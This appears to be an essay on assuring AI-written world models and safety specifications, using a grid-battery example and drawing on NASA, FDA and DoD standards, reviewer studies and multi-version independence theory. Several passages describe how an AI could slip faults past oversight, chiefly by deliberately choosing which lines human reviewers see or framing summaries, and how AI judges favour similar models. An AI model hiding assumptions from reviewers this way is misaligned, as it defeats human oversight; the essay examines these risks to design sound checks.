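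According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, the standard's scores run from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. The top score for validation requires all of the model's outputs to compare favourably with data from the real system across its full operation. A model of normal battery charging might earn that score, but a model of battery fires probably could not, because nobody can start fires at a working installation to collect data. NASA (2026) has also given more attention to the wording of intended uses, adding an appendix on use statements to its handbook for applying the standard.

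The other two sets of rules come from medicine. V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), covers physics-based models of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took the main concepts from V&V 40 for its 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, which covers AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The guidance is non-binding, and the agency's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes it as a draft. The page also lists ten guiding principles, published in January 2026, that FDA officials developed with the European Medicines Agency.

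The draft has seven steps. A company states the question the model will help answer, defines the model's context of use, assesses the risk, plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results along with any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate. Risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be.

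The FDA illustrates this with two invented cases. In the first, an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In the second, an AI model checks how full each vial of a drug is, but staff also measure a sample from every batch. A wrong decision would still be serious, but the model has less influence, so the risk is medium. A battery model used to justify removing the thermal cut-out resembles the first case, and a model for a battery that keeps its cut-out resembles the second. If a model is not credible enough, a company may add other evidence, test more rigorously, add controls, change its modelling approach or stop using the model for that purpose.

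The draft also addresses frequent revisions by letting drug manufacturers agree with the FDA in advance which changes to a model need no new submission. An energy regulator could similarly agree that an AI may lower the battery's cooling constant from 10 to 8 kW per degree as the fans wear, but that any change to the form of the equation requires a new decision.

### Demands that presume a human modeller

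Much of this works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the model, but several demands rely on facts about human authors that do not hold for AI.

| Demand | Who makes it | What changes if an AI wrote the model |
|---|---|---|
| A stated use, and scrutiny in proportion to risk | All four | Nothing |
| An account of uncertainty | DoD, NASA, FDA | Nothing |
| Tests on data that played no part in development | FDA | The AI may already have seen the data |
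| A match with the developer's conceptual description | DoD | The AI may have written the description too |
| A record of use and earlier assessments | DoD | A newly written model has none |
| Properly trained modellers | NASA | No obvious equivalent |
| Details of any pre-trained model and its training data | FDA | The applicant may be unable to get them |

The requirement for a conceptual description matters most. DoD defines verification as determining whether a model accurately represents "the developer's conceptual description and specifications". With a human team, the description records what the engineers intended before they wrote any code, so a mismatch reveals a mistake. An AI can write the code first and then a description that matches it. If the code omits fan failure, the description will too, and verification will miss the omission. The authority could restore the check by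 having engineers write the description, or by locking the AI's description before the AI writes any code.

The FDA also wants developers to explain why they chose their modelling approach. A human modeller can answer follow-up questions from memory of the work. An AI can write an equally convincing explanation that may have little to do with how it arrived at the model, so assessors are safer testing each claim in it.

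Independent test data are harder to find than they used to be. The FDA suggests using data from a different clinical trial or health system, which is sensible for a model that learned from one hospital's records. But a language model may have been trained on published results from hundreds of hospitals or battery laboratories. The authority would therefore need measurements that nobody had published when the AI's training ended, preferably ones the authority commissioned.

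For commercial reasons, a firm that uses another company's AI to write a battery model cannot report what data that AI learned from. The FDA (2026) has sought comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) explains that the paper proposes "master files" through which AI developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models. The FDA already has a similar arrangement for drugs, where the maker of a capsule may not want to reveal its ingredients to the company that fills it. A regulator of world models could copy this arrangement, although a voluntary scheme helps only if AI developers take part.

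It is unclear whether the FDA's draft would cover a program written by AI. The draft concerns AI models whose output supports a decision, but the battery equation is ordinary physics written by an AI, so V&V 40 might suit it better. The draft also excludes AI that only helps to write a submission, provided this does not affect patient safety or the reliability of results. Writing the model itself would surely affect both, so this exclusion would not apply. It would help if an authority adapting these rules mentioned AI authorship explicitly.

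### The arithmetic of model error

In the battery example, a proved specification holds in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This assumes that the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, given that it has been right so far.

With ε = 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. For a model that is right 99.99% of the time, the proof therefore leaves almost 10% of the probability uncovered. The real danger may be smaller, because many errors are harmless.

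Adding up 1,000 error probabilities of at most 10⁻⁴ gives at most 0.1, so the probability of safety is at least 0.9 whether or not the errors are independent. The demanding assumption is that ε holds at every step, in every situation the controller reaches. An average error rate of one in ten thousand is not enough, because the model may be completely wrong about one situation in ten thousand, and a controller may steer toward that situation because the model makes it look profitable. Similarly, an average over many batteries gives no assurance to the owner whose fan is already broken.

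The word "errs" also needs a definition, because a prediction of exactly 47.3 °C is nearly always slightly wrong. If the model predicts a range, it errs when the true temperature falls outside that range. If it predicts probabilities, ε can be the largest difference between the probability it gives to any event at the next step and the true probability. Parmar's "representational risk" averages this difference over the situations a system encounters in use, so it is a helpful summary but not a substitute for ε.

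Testing is the most direct way to estimate ε, and the 3/n limit used earlier for simulated runs also applies here. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Establishing a limit of 10⁻⁶ therefore takes about three million tests without an error. If a single test fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million.

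These tests must be independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three million one-minute tests would take one battery 5.7 years, or 100 batteries three weeks, but all 100 batteries might share the same weather. If the errors depend on the weather and the weather changes from day to day, the three weeks contain only 21 independent tests, and the limit is then 3/21, or 14% per day. Tests run only in April would also not measure the errors under August conditions.

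Testing a world model step by step takes as much battery operation as testing the batteries directly. To guarantee 99% safety over a year of one-minute steps, ε must be about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Showing this by testing requires about 158 million minutes without an error, or 300 years of battery operation. Running 300 batteries for a year without an incident would support the same 1% limit without a world model or a proof.

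Evidence for a world model stays valid longer. If the owner installs a new controller, the 300 incident-free years no longer apply, because they depended on how the old controller behaved. Measurements of how the battery heats and cools still apply, within the range of conditions that engineers tested. Engineers can also test harsh conditions instead of waiting for them to occur, and can rely on well-established physics where an equation follows from it.

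### Remedies and what they cost

The gentlest way to reduce ε is to make the model claim less, as the battery model did when it allowed for a broken fan on a hot day. This is called conservative over-approximation, and in that case it cost three quarters of the permitted heat. The general formula for keeping the battery at or below 50 °C is:

maximum heat = weakest cooling × (50 − hottest air)

If the air can reach 45 °C, the limit is 25 kW. If it can reach 50 °C, the limit is zero and the battery is never allowed to run. Worst cases also combine. If five independent conditions each have a 1% chance of exceeding some value, all five will do so together about once in ten billion occasions, yet the proof must allow for it. At some point the owner and the authority have to agree on which conditions to leave out, and the guarantee depends on that judgement.

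The same method works for people if the model lists the actions they might take without assigning probabilities, which modellers call nondeterminism. For the battery, the list might include requesting any current at any moment or ignoring an alarm for an hour. The proof must then hold for every sequence of listed actions. This avoids estimates that could go out of date, for instance when operators become careless because the controller has always corrected their mistakes. A longer list makes safety harder to prove. If it includes bypassing the controller and forcing full current, no controller can keep the battery safe, so something else, such as a locked cabinet, must prevent the bypass.

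Explicit uncertainty is less drastic because it means weighing the possibilities instead of preparing for the worst one. In the earlier example, the theory that the fans are unreliable had a probability of 9.1%. If it is true, the chance of a failure within a year is about 31%, so the overall chance is about 2.8%. A specification that limits the annual risk of overheating to 1% would then rule out a controller that cannot cope with only one fan. But if the developer had given that theory a starting probability of 1% instead of 10%, the same data would give an overall chance of about 0.28%, and the controller would pass. An authority should therefore set the starting probabilities itself, perhaps from the fan manufacturer's repair records, before it sees which value the controller needs.

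Some methods draw a boundary instead of calculating a probability. Parmar mentions MOReL, which divides situations into known and unknown and penalises a controller for entering unknown ones. This makes the controller more cautious, but the boundary comes from the same data as the model.

Run-time monitoring looks for errors during operation by comparing the measured temperature with the model's prediction. If they differ too much, the monitor switches control to a simple backup. Suppose that heating the battery by one degree takes 20,000 kJ, and that a fan fails when the battery is at 50 °C in 30 °C air and the current is producing 200 kW of heat. The model predicts that the battery will stay at 50 °C, but its temperature starts to rise by 0.3 degrees a minute. A monitor set to react to a one-degree difference would do so after about three and a half minutes. The battery would take about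 19 minutes to reach 55 °C, which leaves nearly 16 minutes to cut the current. If poor sensors meant the monitor had to wait for a four-degree difference, about four minutes would remain.

This arrangement lets the authority rely on a much smaller world model to judge whether the backup is safe. In that model, a battery without current cools down when the surrounding air is cooler, which engineers can test thoroughly in a few weeks. The AI's elaborate model then mostly affects how well the battery performs, and its errors lead to shutdowns instead of fires. This works only if the sensors are reliable, the monitor reacts in time and the backup is safe from every state in which it might take over.

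Dalrymple and colleagues want the relevant parts of a world model to be auditable or open to monitoring at run time. Zou adds that a system should detect a broken assumption and determine how it affects safety. Monitoring also produces false alarms, which do harm if they shut down the battery just as the grid needs it. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot safely switch off. The aircraft's backup must be able to fly and land it, which requires a far larger model than a battery's off switch does.

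### Causes that nobody included

All of these remedies cover only possibilities that somebody thought of. Over-approximation widens the ranges of quantities already in the model, a probability distribution covers the theories on its list, and a monitor checks what its sensors measure. If a batch of cells has a manufacturing defect that no theory mentions, none of the calculations will include it. The number ε does not help either, because tests on sound cells cannot bound the error rate for defective ones. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the related worry that the world is too complex to model by saying that a world model should include uncertainty about itself, but that uncertainty comes from the same list of theories.

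The objection is correct that no measurement of known conditions can limit the probability of an unknown one. It is less convincing about protection, because a safeguard can work without anyone knowing the cause of the problem. The earlier temperature proof holds as long as outside influences add no more than a fixed amount each minute, whether the heat comes from the sun, dust on the fans or a nearby fire. The monitor also reacts to a rising temperature without identifying the cause.

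A cause missing from the world model is most dangerous when the measurements don't show its effects or the backup can't stop them. For example, one defective battery cell among thousands can go into thermal runaway while the average temperature hardly changes, and cutting the current does not stop it. Engineers can add a sensor to every module, a gas detector, and walls that keep a fire from spreading. They can do this without knowing why a cell might fail, but they have to realise that a single failing cell can be dangerous.

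Records of past failures can be used to estimate roughly the risk from causes that a world model omits. Suppose the records of similar battery installations cover 10,000 battery-years and include three fires from causes that the designers had left out of their analyses. With 95% confidence, the rate of such fires is below about 0.08% per battery per year. This limit includes causes that nobody can name, but it applies to a new battery only if unforeseen causes start fires in it about as often as they did in the old ones. That assumption is weaker for an AI-built model, because the records reflect what human designers overlooked and an AI may overlook different things.

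An authority could test an AI's ability to build world models by giving it the original documents for older installations and checking whether its models include the causes of later accidents there. The accident reports would have to be unpublished, since an AI that had read them in training could pass by recalling the causes.

Even a rough allowance for surprises would help the authority decide where further effort is worthwhile. If unknown causes might contribute 0.08% a year, a proof that lowers the known risk from one in a million to one in a billion hardly changes the total, and the owner would do more good by spending the money on gas detectors. But the allowance is only as reliable as the incident record it is based on. Grid batteries have years of incident reports and can be switched off. An AI system that advises millions of people has no comparable record and could do harm in many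 ways that no sensor measures, so an authority would have little basis for estimating what is missing from its world model.

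## Review by human experts

Measurements cannot reveal everything a world model leaves out, which is one reason guaranteed-safe AI programmes also want people to read the model. ARIA's original thesis required teams of humans to audit every model. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that careful review and testing of specifications matter more than ever now that AI can write the proofs.

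An audit should establish the things the proof takes for granted, which involves three jobs. The first is working out exactly what the formulas allow. A competent reader of the battery specification would notice that it limits only the average temperature. The second is judging the assumptions. Judging whether the fans remove 10 kW per degree, for example, requires knowledge of fans rather than skill in logic. The third is deciding what risk is acceptable, such as whether to allow one fire in 10,000 battery-years or one in 100,000.

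These jobs need different people. A logician may read the formulas well but know nothing about cooling. Neither a logician nor a battery engineer has any special right to decide how much danger the neighbours should accept. A single signature on an audit report doesn't show which jobs the signatory did, so an authority should ask for a separate signature for each job.

### How well people read specifications

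Researchers often describe formal specifications as easy for people to interpret. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, a notation for rules about how things change over time. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test, in which they asked 62 adults to judge specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw 30 combinations of starting positions and a specification, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. If not, they also had to say whether the specification allowed a loss or no plan could meet it. Participants received instructions and practice questions with feedback, and earned money for right answers.

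On average, the participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so approving all of them without reading would have scored about 50%. The participants usually approved both the valid specifications and those that allowed a loss, and in an audit wrongly approving a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored only modestly higher (a correlation of 0.28), and they were particularly prone to overconfidence. Participants in general were almost as confident when wrong as when right, so an auditor's confidence is a poor guide to whether the audit is correct.

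The result may understate how well professional auditors would do. Only 13 of the 62 participants knew formal methods well, and a paid survey gives people much less time than an audit. But earlier studies of trained people, which Siu and colleagues summarise, also found frequent mistakes. Students on a verification course recognised the symbols of Z, a specification language, 89% of the time, but correctly interpreted logical implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63%.

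In another group of studies, computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification referred to real objects. This is a concern for the battery, because a reader who sees "temperature" may assume its usual meaning and not look up the definition. Years of experience predicted accuracy best, while short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. An authority should therefore choose auditors for their experience, and preferably test them as well.

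Specifications seem to be easier to read than to write. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) reports that people made many more mistakes when translating English into temporal logic than in the study's other tasks. This is mildly encouraging for having AI systems write the specifications and people check them.

### Experiments with AI-written specifications

An authority would most like to know what share of faults experts find in AI-written specifications. Recent experiments come close to measuring this share but don't establish it.

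In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten participants made 120 assessments of specifications that language models had drawn from food-safety regulations. The specifications were written in Gherkin, a structured form of plain English, so participants didn't need to read formal logic. They left 105 comments, of which 64 pointed out possible problems, and every participant raised at least three such problems. This is good evidence that people can criticise AI-written specifications in a format they can read. The study doesn't give a detection rate, because the total number of faults in the specifications wasn't known.

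In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated 70 pairs of C code and specification. All had at least three years of programming experience and had studied the specification language. They didn't know which specifications came from which AI system and which were the reference versions. They rated the specifications from SpecSyn, the system under test, as understandable and accurate, and they agreed more closely about the accuracy of these than about the accuracy of specifications from any other source.

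Agreement of this kind can be misleading. Lahiri describes a two-line specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements shared by two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and the result to contain no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", although a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The specification's length is unlikely to explain their mistake. Automated tests found the fault. Across the whole set, the tests exposed three specifications with wrong labels and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors, and the reviewers had missed all five.

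In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to translate mathematical problems and their proofs into Lean. Each person worked on three problems with AI tools and three without. Over the 42 trials, access to the tools raised the chance of a correct result by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50) and had no clear effect on the time taken. Five participants did most of the work themselves and used AI for small pieces. One participant, who had little experience of Lean or mathematics, let AI do most of the work and solved only one of the six problems.

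The result is a reason to doubt that an inexperienced auditor could make up for a lack of knowledge by relying on AI. It is weak evidence, though, because it comes from one person and the experiment took place before coding agents became popular.

In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students with only six weeks' experience in the verification language Dafny succeeded on 85.7% of tasks when they had an AI tool. But each task came with tests that would pass only if the specification was correct. An auditor of a new battery specification would have no such tests unless somebody wrote them first.

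Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, could make all of this worse. Lahiri argues that AI-written code is plausible by construction, which makes its errors harder to spot than those in handwritten code. The same could well be true of specifications, particularly if each one comes with a fluent explanation. None of these experiments isolated automation bias. Participants in Siu's study leaned towards approval, but the study did not compare human authors with machines.

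In a simple, direct test, an authority could give its reviewers specifications with known faults, tell half of the reviewers that an engineer wrote them and the other half that an AI did, and compare how many faults each group found. The test would also provide the missing detection rate, although the estimate would be imprecise if the test were small. A reviewer who finds 14 of 20 planted faults has a measured rate of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%.

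### Assumptions that experts missed

A reviewer who reads every formula correctly can still accept a false assumption about the world. The best evidence comes from software that experts had already verified. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. In these systems, several servers cooperate to store data or process requests. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the team found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

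Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The team found none in the verified protocols, although it searched them for more than eight months.

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the environment the systems ran in. Verdi's developers had assumed that a server would receive each client request in one piece, so the server crashed when only part of a request arrived. Chapar's algorithm needed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could replace new data with old. Any network engineer would have recognised these assumptions as false, but only after noticing that the proofs depended on them.

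One of the specification bugs shows that experts can disagree about what a specification guarantees. IronFleet's servers recognised repeated requests and carried out each one only once, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines of the program, and it still passed verification. A bank relying on such a program could have processed a customer's payment twice. The developers replied that they already knew about the omission and that, in their view, the property they claimed to have proved didn't include this protection. Fonseca and colleagues admit that the gap wasn't obvious to them at first.

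The developers then noted in a code comment that the specification does not cover repeated requests. An accreditation record should also list what the specification does not cover, because a reader can easily assume that it covers whatever such specifications usually do.

No review of the premises would have caught the most alarming tool bug. IronFleet's build program incorrectly parsed the verifier's messages, so if the underlying prover crashed, it would report that any program had passed, including one that asserted a falsehood.

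In the study, the faulty components typically had only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of everything the guarantees relied on, so a reviewer with limited time has a good idea of where to begin. The team also built a testing toolkit that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that people who didn't write a specification should write the tests for it.

These lessons come from three prototypes that humans wrote. An AI might make mistaken assumptions in different places, and an authority would learn where only by recording the faults its reviewers find.

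### How much people can read

Suppose an expert can inspect 150 lines of formal text an hour. This assumed rate is probably not too low. Fonseca and colleagues studied three systems with about 108,000 lines in total. Eight months of full-time work on them comes to fewer than 80 lines an hour for one person, although the team also wrote tests in that time.

At 150 lines an hour, one reader needs 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, to read a world model of 90,000 lines. That would be practical for a power station or an airliner if the model stayed the same. But if the AI changes 4,500 lines a week, spread evenly through the model, as it learns more about the battery, more and more of the changes fall in parts the reader has already finished. The reader covers 6,000 lines a week and has to reread the changed lines, so the review takes about 28 weeks instead of 15. If the AI changes more than 6,000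 lines a week, the reader never catches up.

Ten readers could cover the original 90,000 lines in a week and a half, but each would know only a tenth of the model. If the authority divides the lines at random, two clauses that are harmless alone but dangerous together have a 90% chance of going to different readers. Somebody would also have to study how the parts fit together, and adding readers does little to speed that up.

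Real projects have already reached this scale. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 trusted lines, which would take 173 hours to inspect. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes Claude's proofs about open-source libraries. If the ratio were the same, those proofs would rest on 720,000 trusted lines, which would take one person 4,800 hours to read. The true number could be much smaller, because many of the proofs can share one description of the processor.

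Verified systems are meanwhile getting faster to build. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist in formal methods and a fleet of AI agents built a verified system in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. Earlier verified systems took expert teams years. The author doesn't present the project as typical, but if one person can direct such a project in five weeks, an independent audit could easily take longer than building the system did.

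The estimate also makes the process look better than it is, because it counts a line as inspected once somebody has read it. Siu and colleagues found evidence that people can read a specification without understanding what it allows.

### Aids for reviewers

ARIA's programme treats this mismatch as a research problem. Ammann wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and that record where each choice in a model came from. HASH, a software company, leads this part of the programme. Most of the proposals are meant either to make each judgement easier or to reduce the number people have to make.

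Concrete cases make a specification easier to judge. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) checked formulas that an AI had derived from a driving code. Comparing a formula with the original text, which averaged 273 words, was difficult and slow, so the study generated the shortest sequence of events that would break each formula and asked three people whether it would also break the written rule. If most of them said no, the formula was wrong.

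This check covers only recordings that the specification forbids, so it misses dangerous ones that the specification allows. For the battery rule about average temperature, reviewers might see a recording with every cell at 56 °C. They would agree that this is dangerous, and the formula would pass the check even though it also allows one cell to reach 72 °C. A safety audit should therefore focus on recordings that the specification allows, especially those close to known accidents.

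*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) goes further and builds the specification from such judgements. The user labels example sequences as right or wrong and, when possible, answers questions in plain language, so nobody has to read a formula. The worked example used a simulated user, so it doesn't show how well real people would do. They would presumably get tired and sometimes contradict themselves.

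Provenance records help reviewers check assumptions. If the model links the figure of 10 kW per degree to a test report, an engineer can open the report and see that both fans were running. Ammann also wants the database to keep failed attempts. Suppose the AI first wrote a battery model that included fan failure, could not prove the controller safe, and then removed fan failure from the model. The finished file would look ordinary, but a reviewer could see in the history that fan failure had been removed and ask why.

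ARIA also hopes to make the models themselves easier to follow, partly through diagrams. HASH, for instance, has built an editor for Petri nets, which show a process as a network of conditions and the events that change them. In the study by Siu and colleagues, however, neither indented English nor a decision tree produced significantly better judgements than the raw formula. So although an engineer may well find a Petri net more natural than pages of logic, the developers of a readable modelling language should have to show that people find more planted faults when they use it.

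A short top-level statement more reliably reduces how much reviewers must read. If the authority cares only that no cell exceeds 55 °C, a proof can show that thousands of lower-level clauses together guarantee this, and nobody has to read the clauses. Lahiri makes a similar point about programs, where one well-chosen rule about a data structure can replace hundreds of rules about individual functions. Reviewers must still read every definition the short statement depends on, including the definition of a cell's temperature.

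World models are harder to shorten, because a proof may rely on any part of them. But the developer could list the facts that a particular proof uses. The earlier proof about the battery's temperature needed only three: the factor of 0.9, the one-degree limit on disturbances and the starting temperature. Even if those facts came from a model of 90,000 lines, the engineers could put most of their effort into checking them.

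If too much remains to read in full, an authority could inspect a random sample. Reading 9,000 of the 90,000 lines takes 60 hours. If 20 faulty lines are scattered through the model, the sample has an 88% chance of containing at least one. If reviewers recognise only half of the faults they read, the chance of finding at least one drops to 64%. Sampling is a reasonable way to judge the general standard of an AI's work, but a sample of this size has a 90% chance of missing a single fatal line.

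### When the AI chooses what people see

Random samples often miss a single fault, so an AI system could instead select the lines for reviewers to check. Ammann wants tools that direct reviewers' attention to where it is needed most. But whoever selects the evidence also influences the verdict. Suppose an AI shows a reviewer 900 lines out of 90,000, and the line that fixes the cooling at 10 kW per degree isn't among them. The reviewer may work carefully for six hours, find nothing wrong and approve the model without having seen its weakest assumption.

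An AI could influence human reviewers without deceiving them. If it learned from earlier audits, it would tend to highlight the kinds of fault that earlier auditors reported and pass over the kinds they missed. It could also influence reviewers through its summaries, or by giving them 40 trivial decisions to make before an important one.

Human reviewers never see everything, even when no AI selects what they read. They read the first files more carefully than the last, and they look for mistakes they have met before. An AI's selection only has to be better than that. An authority could test this by having reviewers read both the AI's selection and a random sample that the authority drew itself. If they find 12 faults per thousand lines in the AI's selection and three in the random sample, the AI is directing them well. The authority could also test the selection by planting errors.

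I find no fault with this reply as far as careless selection goes.

The two tests of an AI's selection are much weaker against an AI that hides one particular line on purpose, because such an AI could select well in every other case and pass both. An authority can limit the damage by treating the selection as a source of objections and never as evidence that the remaining lines are sound. People should also read the most important material in full, which means the top-level statement, its definitions and the facts the proof uses. If that material is too long for them to read, human review alone gives the authority no good way to rule out a deliberate omission, and a second AI reviewer helps only if it doesn't share the first one's blind spots or aims.

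### Deciding what risk is acceptable

Experts can explain what a limit on risk would mean in practice. If a country has 5,000 grid batteries and the specification allows each of them one fire in 10,000 years, the country should expect up to one fire every two years. Whether that is tolerable depends on who would be hurt, who benefits from the batteries and what the alternatives are. Engineers' opinions on this question deserve no more weight than those of people who live near the batteries.

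Ammann wants the people a specification affects to deliberate about such limits, and is interested in bargaining methods for combining their preferences when they disagree. The aim is a specification they would endorse after reflection. This standard is more demanding than a regulator's signature and takes longer to meet.

An AI that prepares the material for these discussions could also influence them. "Each battery is 99.99% safe every year" and "expect a fire every two years" can describe the same limit but are likely to get different reactions. The authority should therefore choose the wording itself or show people several versions.

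Experts then have to confirm that the formula counts the events people had in mind. If the neighbours agreed to a limit on fires, but the specification counts only fires that spread beyond one module, the proof allows a risk that the neighbours did not agree to.

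## Cross-checking by independently trained models

A second AI system can make up for gaps in human review only if it doesn't overlook the same problems as the first. In a cross-check, several AI systems do the same job separately and a program compares the results. Engineers have tried this with human authors. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an earlier project on nuclear reactor safety software that began with two independent formal specifications. The developers checked mathematically whether the two were consistent and repaired the faults this exposed before anyone wrote the programs.

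### How a cross-check works

Suppose the written requirement for the grid battery is that the controller must shut it down after ten minutes above 50 °C in any hour. An authority could cross-check the formal version as follows:

1. The authority gives the requirement to two language models from different developers and keeps each from seeing the other's work.
2. Each language model writes a formal specification.
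3. A solver searches for a recording of the battery that one specification accepts and the other rejects.
4. If no such recording exists, the solver proves that the specifications are equivalent, and a proof checker can confirm this. If the solver finds one, people decide which specification is right, and the search starts again with the corrected text.

One language model might read the requirement as ten minutes in a row, and the other as ten minutes in total. The solver could then return a recording in which the battery spends nine minutes at 51 °C, one minute at 49 °C and another nine at 51 °C without shutting down. The time at 51 °C totals 18 minutes, but no single stretch reaches ten. Engineers can quickly decide which reading is correct, although they may never have noticed the ambiguity themselves. The solver can also run out of time, which leaves open whether the two specifications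 agree.

World models need a looser comparison, because two good ones may simplify different things and will rarely match exactly. The solver can search for conditions in which their predictions differ by more than, say, two degrees. If one model has constant cooling and the other has cooling that weakens as dust collects on the fans, the solver would find that their predictions differ for a battery with dusty fans. Engineers can then measure such a battery to see which prediction is more accurate.

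An authority can sometimes use both results instead of choosing between them, by requiring the safety proof to hold in both world models and allowing only behaviour that both specifications accept. A danger then gets through only if both AI systems missed it. The drawback is that the controller must meet whichever requirement is stricter at each point, even where it is needlessly strict.

In a cross-check, a solver compares the two models' work. When one language model criticises another's work instead, it reads the other's text and may adopt its interpretation, and the verdict depends on the critic's judgement. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models judge the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers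 controlled for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test. This favouritism cannot affect a solver's comparison, but a mistake that both models make will still pass the cross-check.

### Why separate authors fail together

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. For two specifications, A and B, this means:

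P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

Here a specification fails when it gives the wrong verdict on a recording, for example by accepting a dangerous one. Whether two specifications are independent therefore depends on which recordings they fail on, not on how they are written. A specification in temporal logic and one in Lean may have no lines in common, but if both limit the average temperature, they will accept recordings of the same overheated cells.

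Keeping the authors apart does not produce independence either. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for computer programs, and the argument carries over to specifications. Let θ(x) be the probability that a version fails on input x, if chance picks the version from all those that such authors might write. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies. Two authors who work separately both fail on a given input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives:

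P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E θ)² + Var θ

E θ is the average failure rate, and its square is the probability that two models both fail on an input if their failures are independent. Var θ is the variance of the difficulty. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that can occur are equally difficult.

Suppose each version fails on 1% of inputs on average. Independence would make both fail on one input in 10,000. But if all the failures fall on a tenth of the inputs, and each version fails on 10% of those, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, or one in 1,000. The more concentrated the difficulty, the less the second version helps:

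| Share of inputs that cause all the failures | Chance that a version fails on one of them | Chance that both versions fail on a random input |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2% | 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 1% | 100% | 1 in 100 |

In the last row, the second version adds nothing. For the battery, the easy inputs might be recordings in which every sensor works, and the hard ones recordings in which two sensors disagree. If one author mishandles a recording, that shows the recording is hard, so the other author is more likely to have mishandled it too.

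A way to improve on this result is to make the authors work differently, so that they find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the formula to two methods of development, each with its own difficulty:

P(both fail) = E θ_A × E θ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. Suppose again that each version fails on 10% of a difficult tenth of the inputs. If the two difficult tenths are the same, both versions fail on one input in 1,000. If half of each tenth overlaps with the other, both fail on one in 2,000. If the tenths do not overlap, the versions never fail together, whereas independent versions sometimes would.

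Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in their review *Modelling software design diversity*, doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They also warn that a very different second method may be so much less reliable that using both methods produces a worse pair than using the better method twice. The formulas also give averages over all the pairs that might be written, while an authority has to judge one particular pair.

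For AI authors, forced diversity could mean building one world model from physical laws and the other from measurements, or writing one specification from the requirement and the other from accident reports. Rewording the prompt is unlikely to be enough. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that asked for unconventional solutions. The choice of prompt had almost no effect on whether programs failed on the same tests.

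### The 1986 experiment and its repetition with AI

Knight and Leveson tested independence in N-version programming, in which several programs written from one specification run side by side and a vote decides the output. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same Pascal program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work and sent their questions by email so that no hints would slip out in conversation. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

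Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked the results against those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 inputs with shared failures.

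About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, several students had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one forgot that the middle point can be in either of two positions relative to the others. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed so far all involved students from both universities, so a shared teacher did not explain them. They did not blame the specification either, because they had rewritten it after an earlier project exposed its ambiguities.

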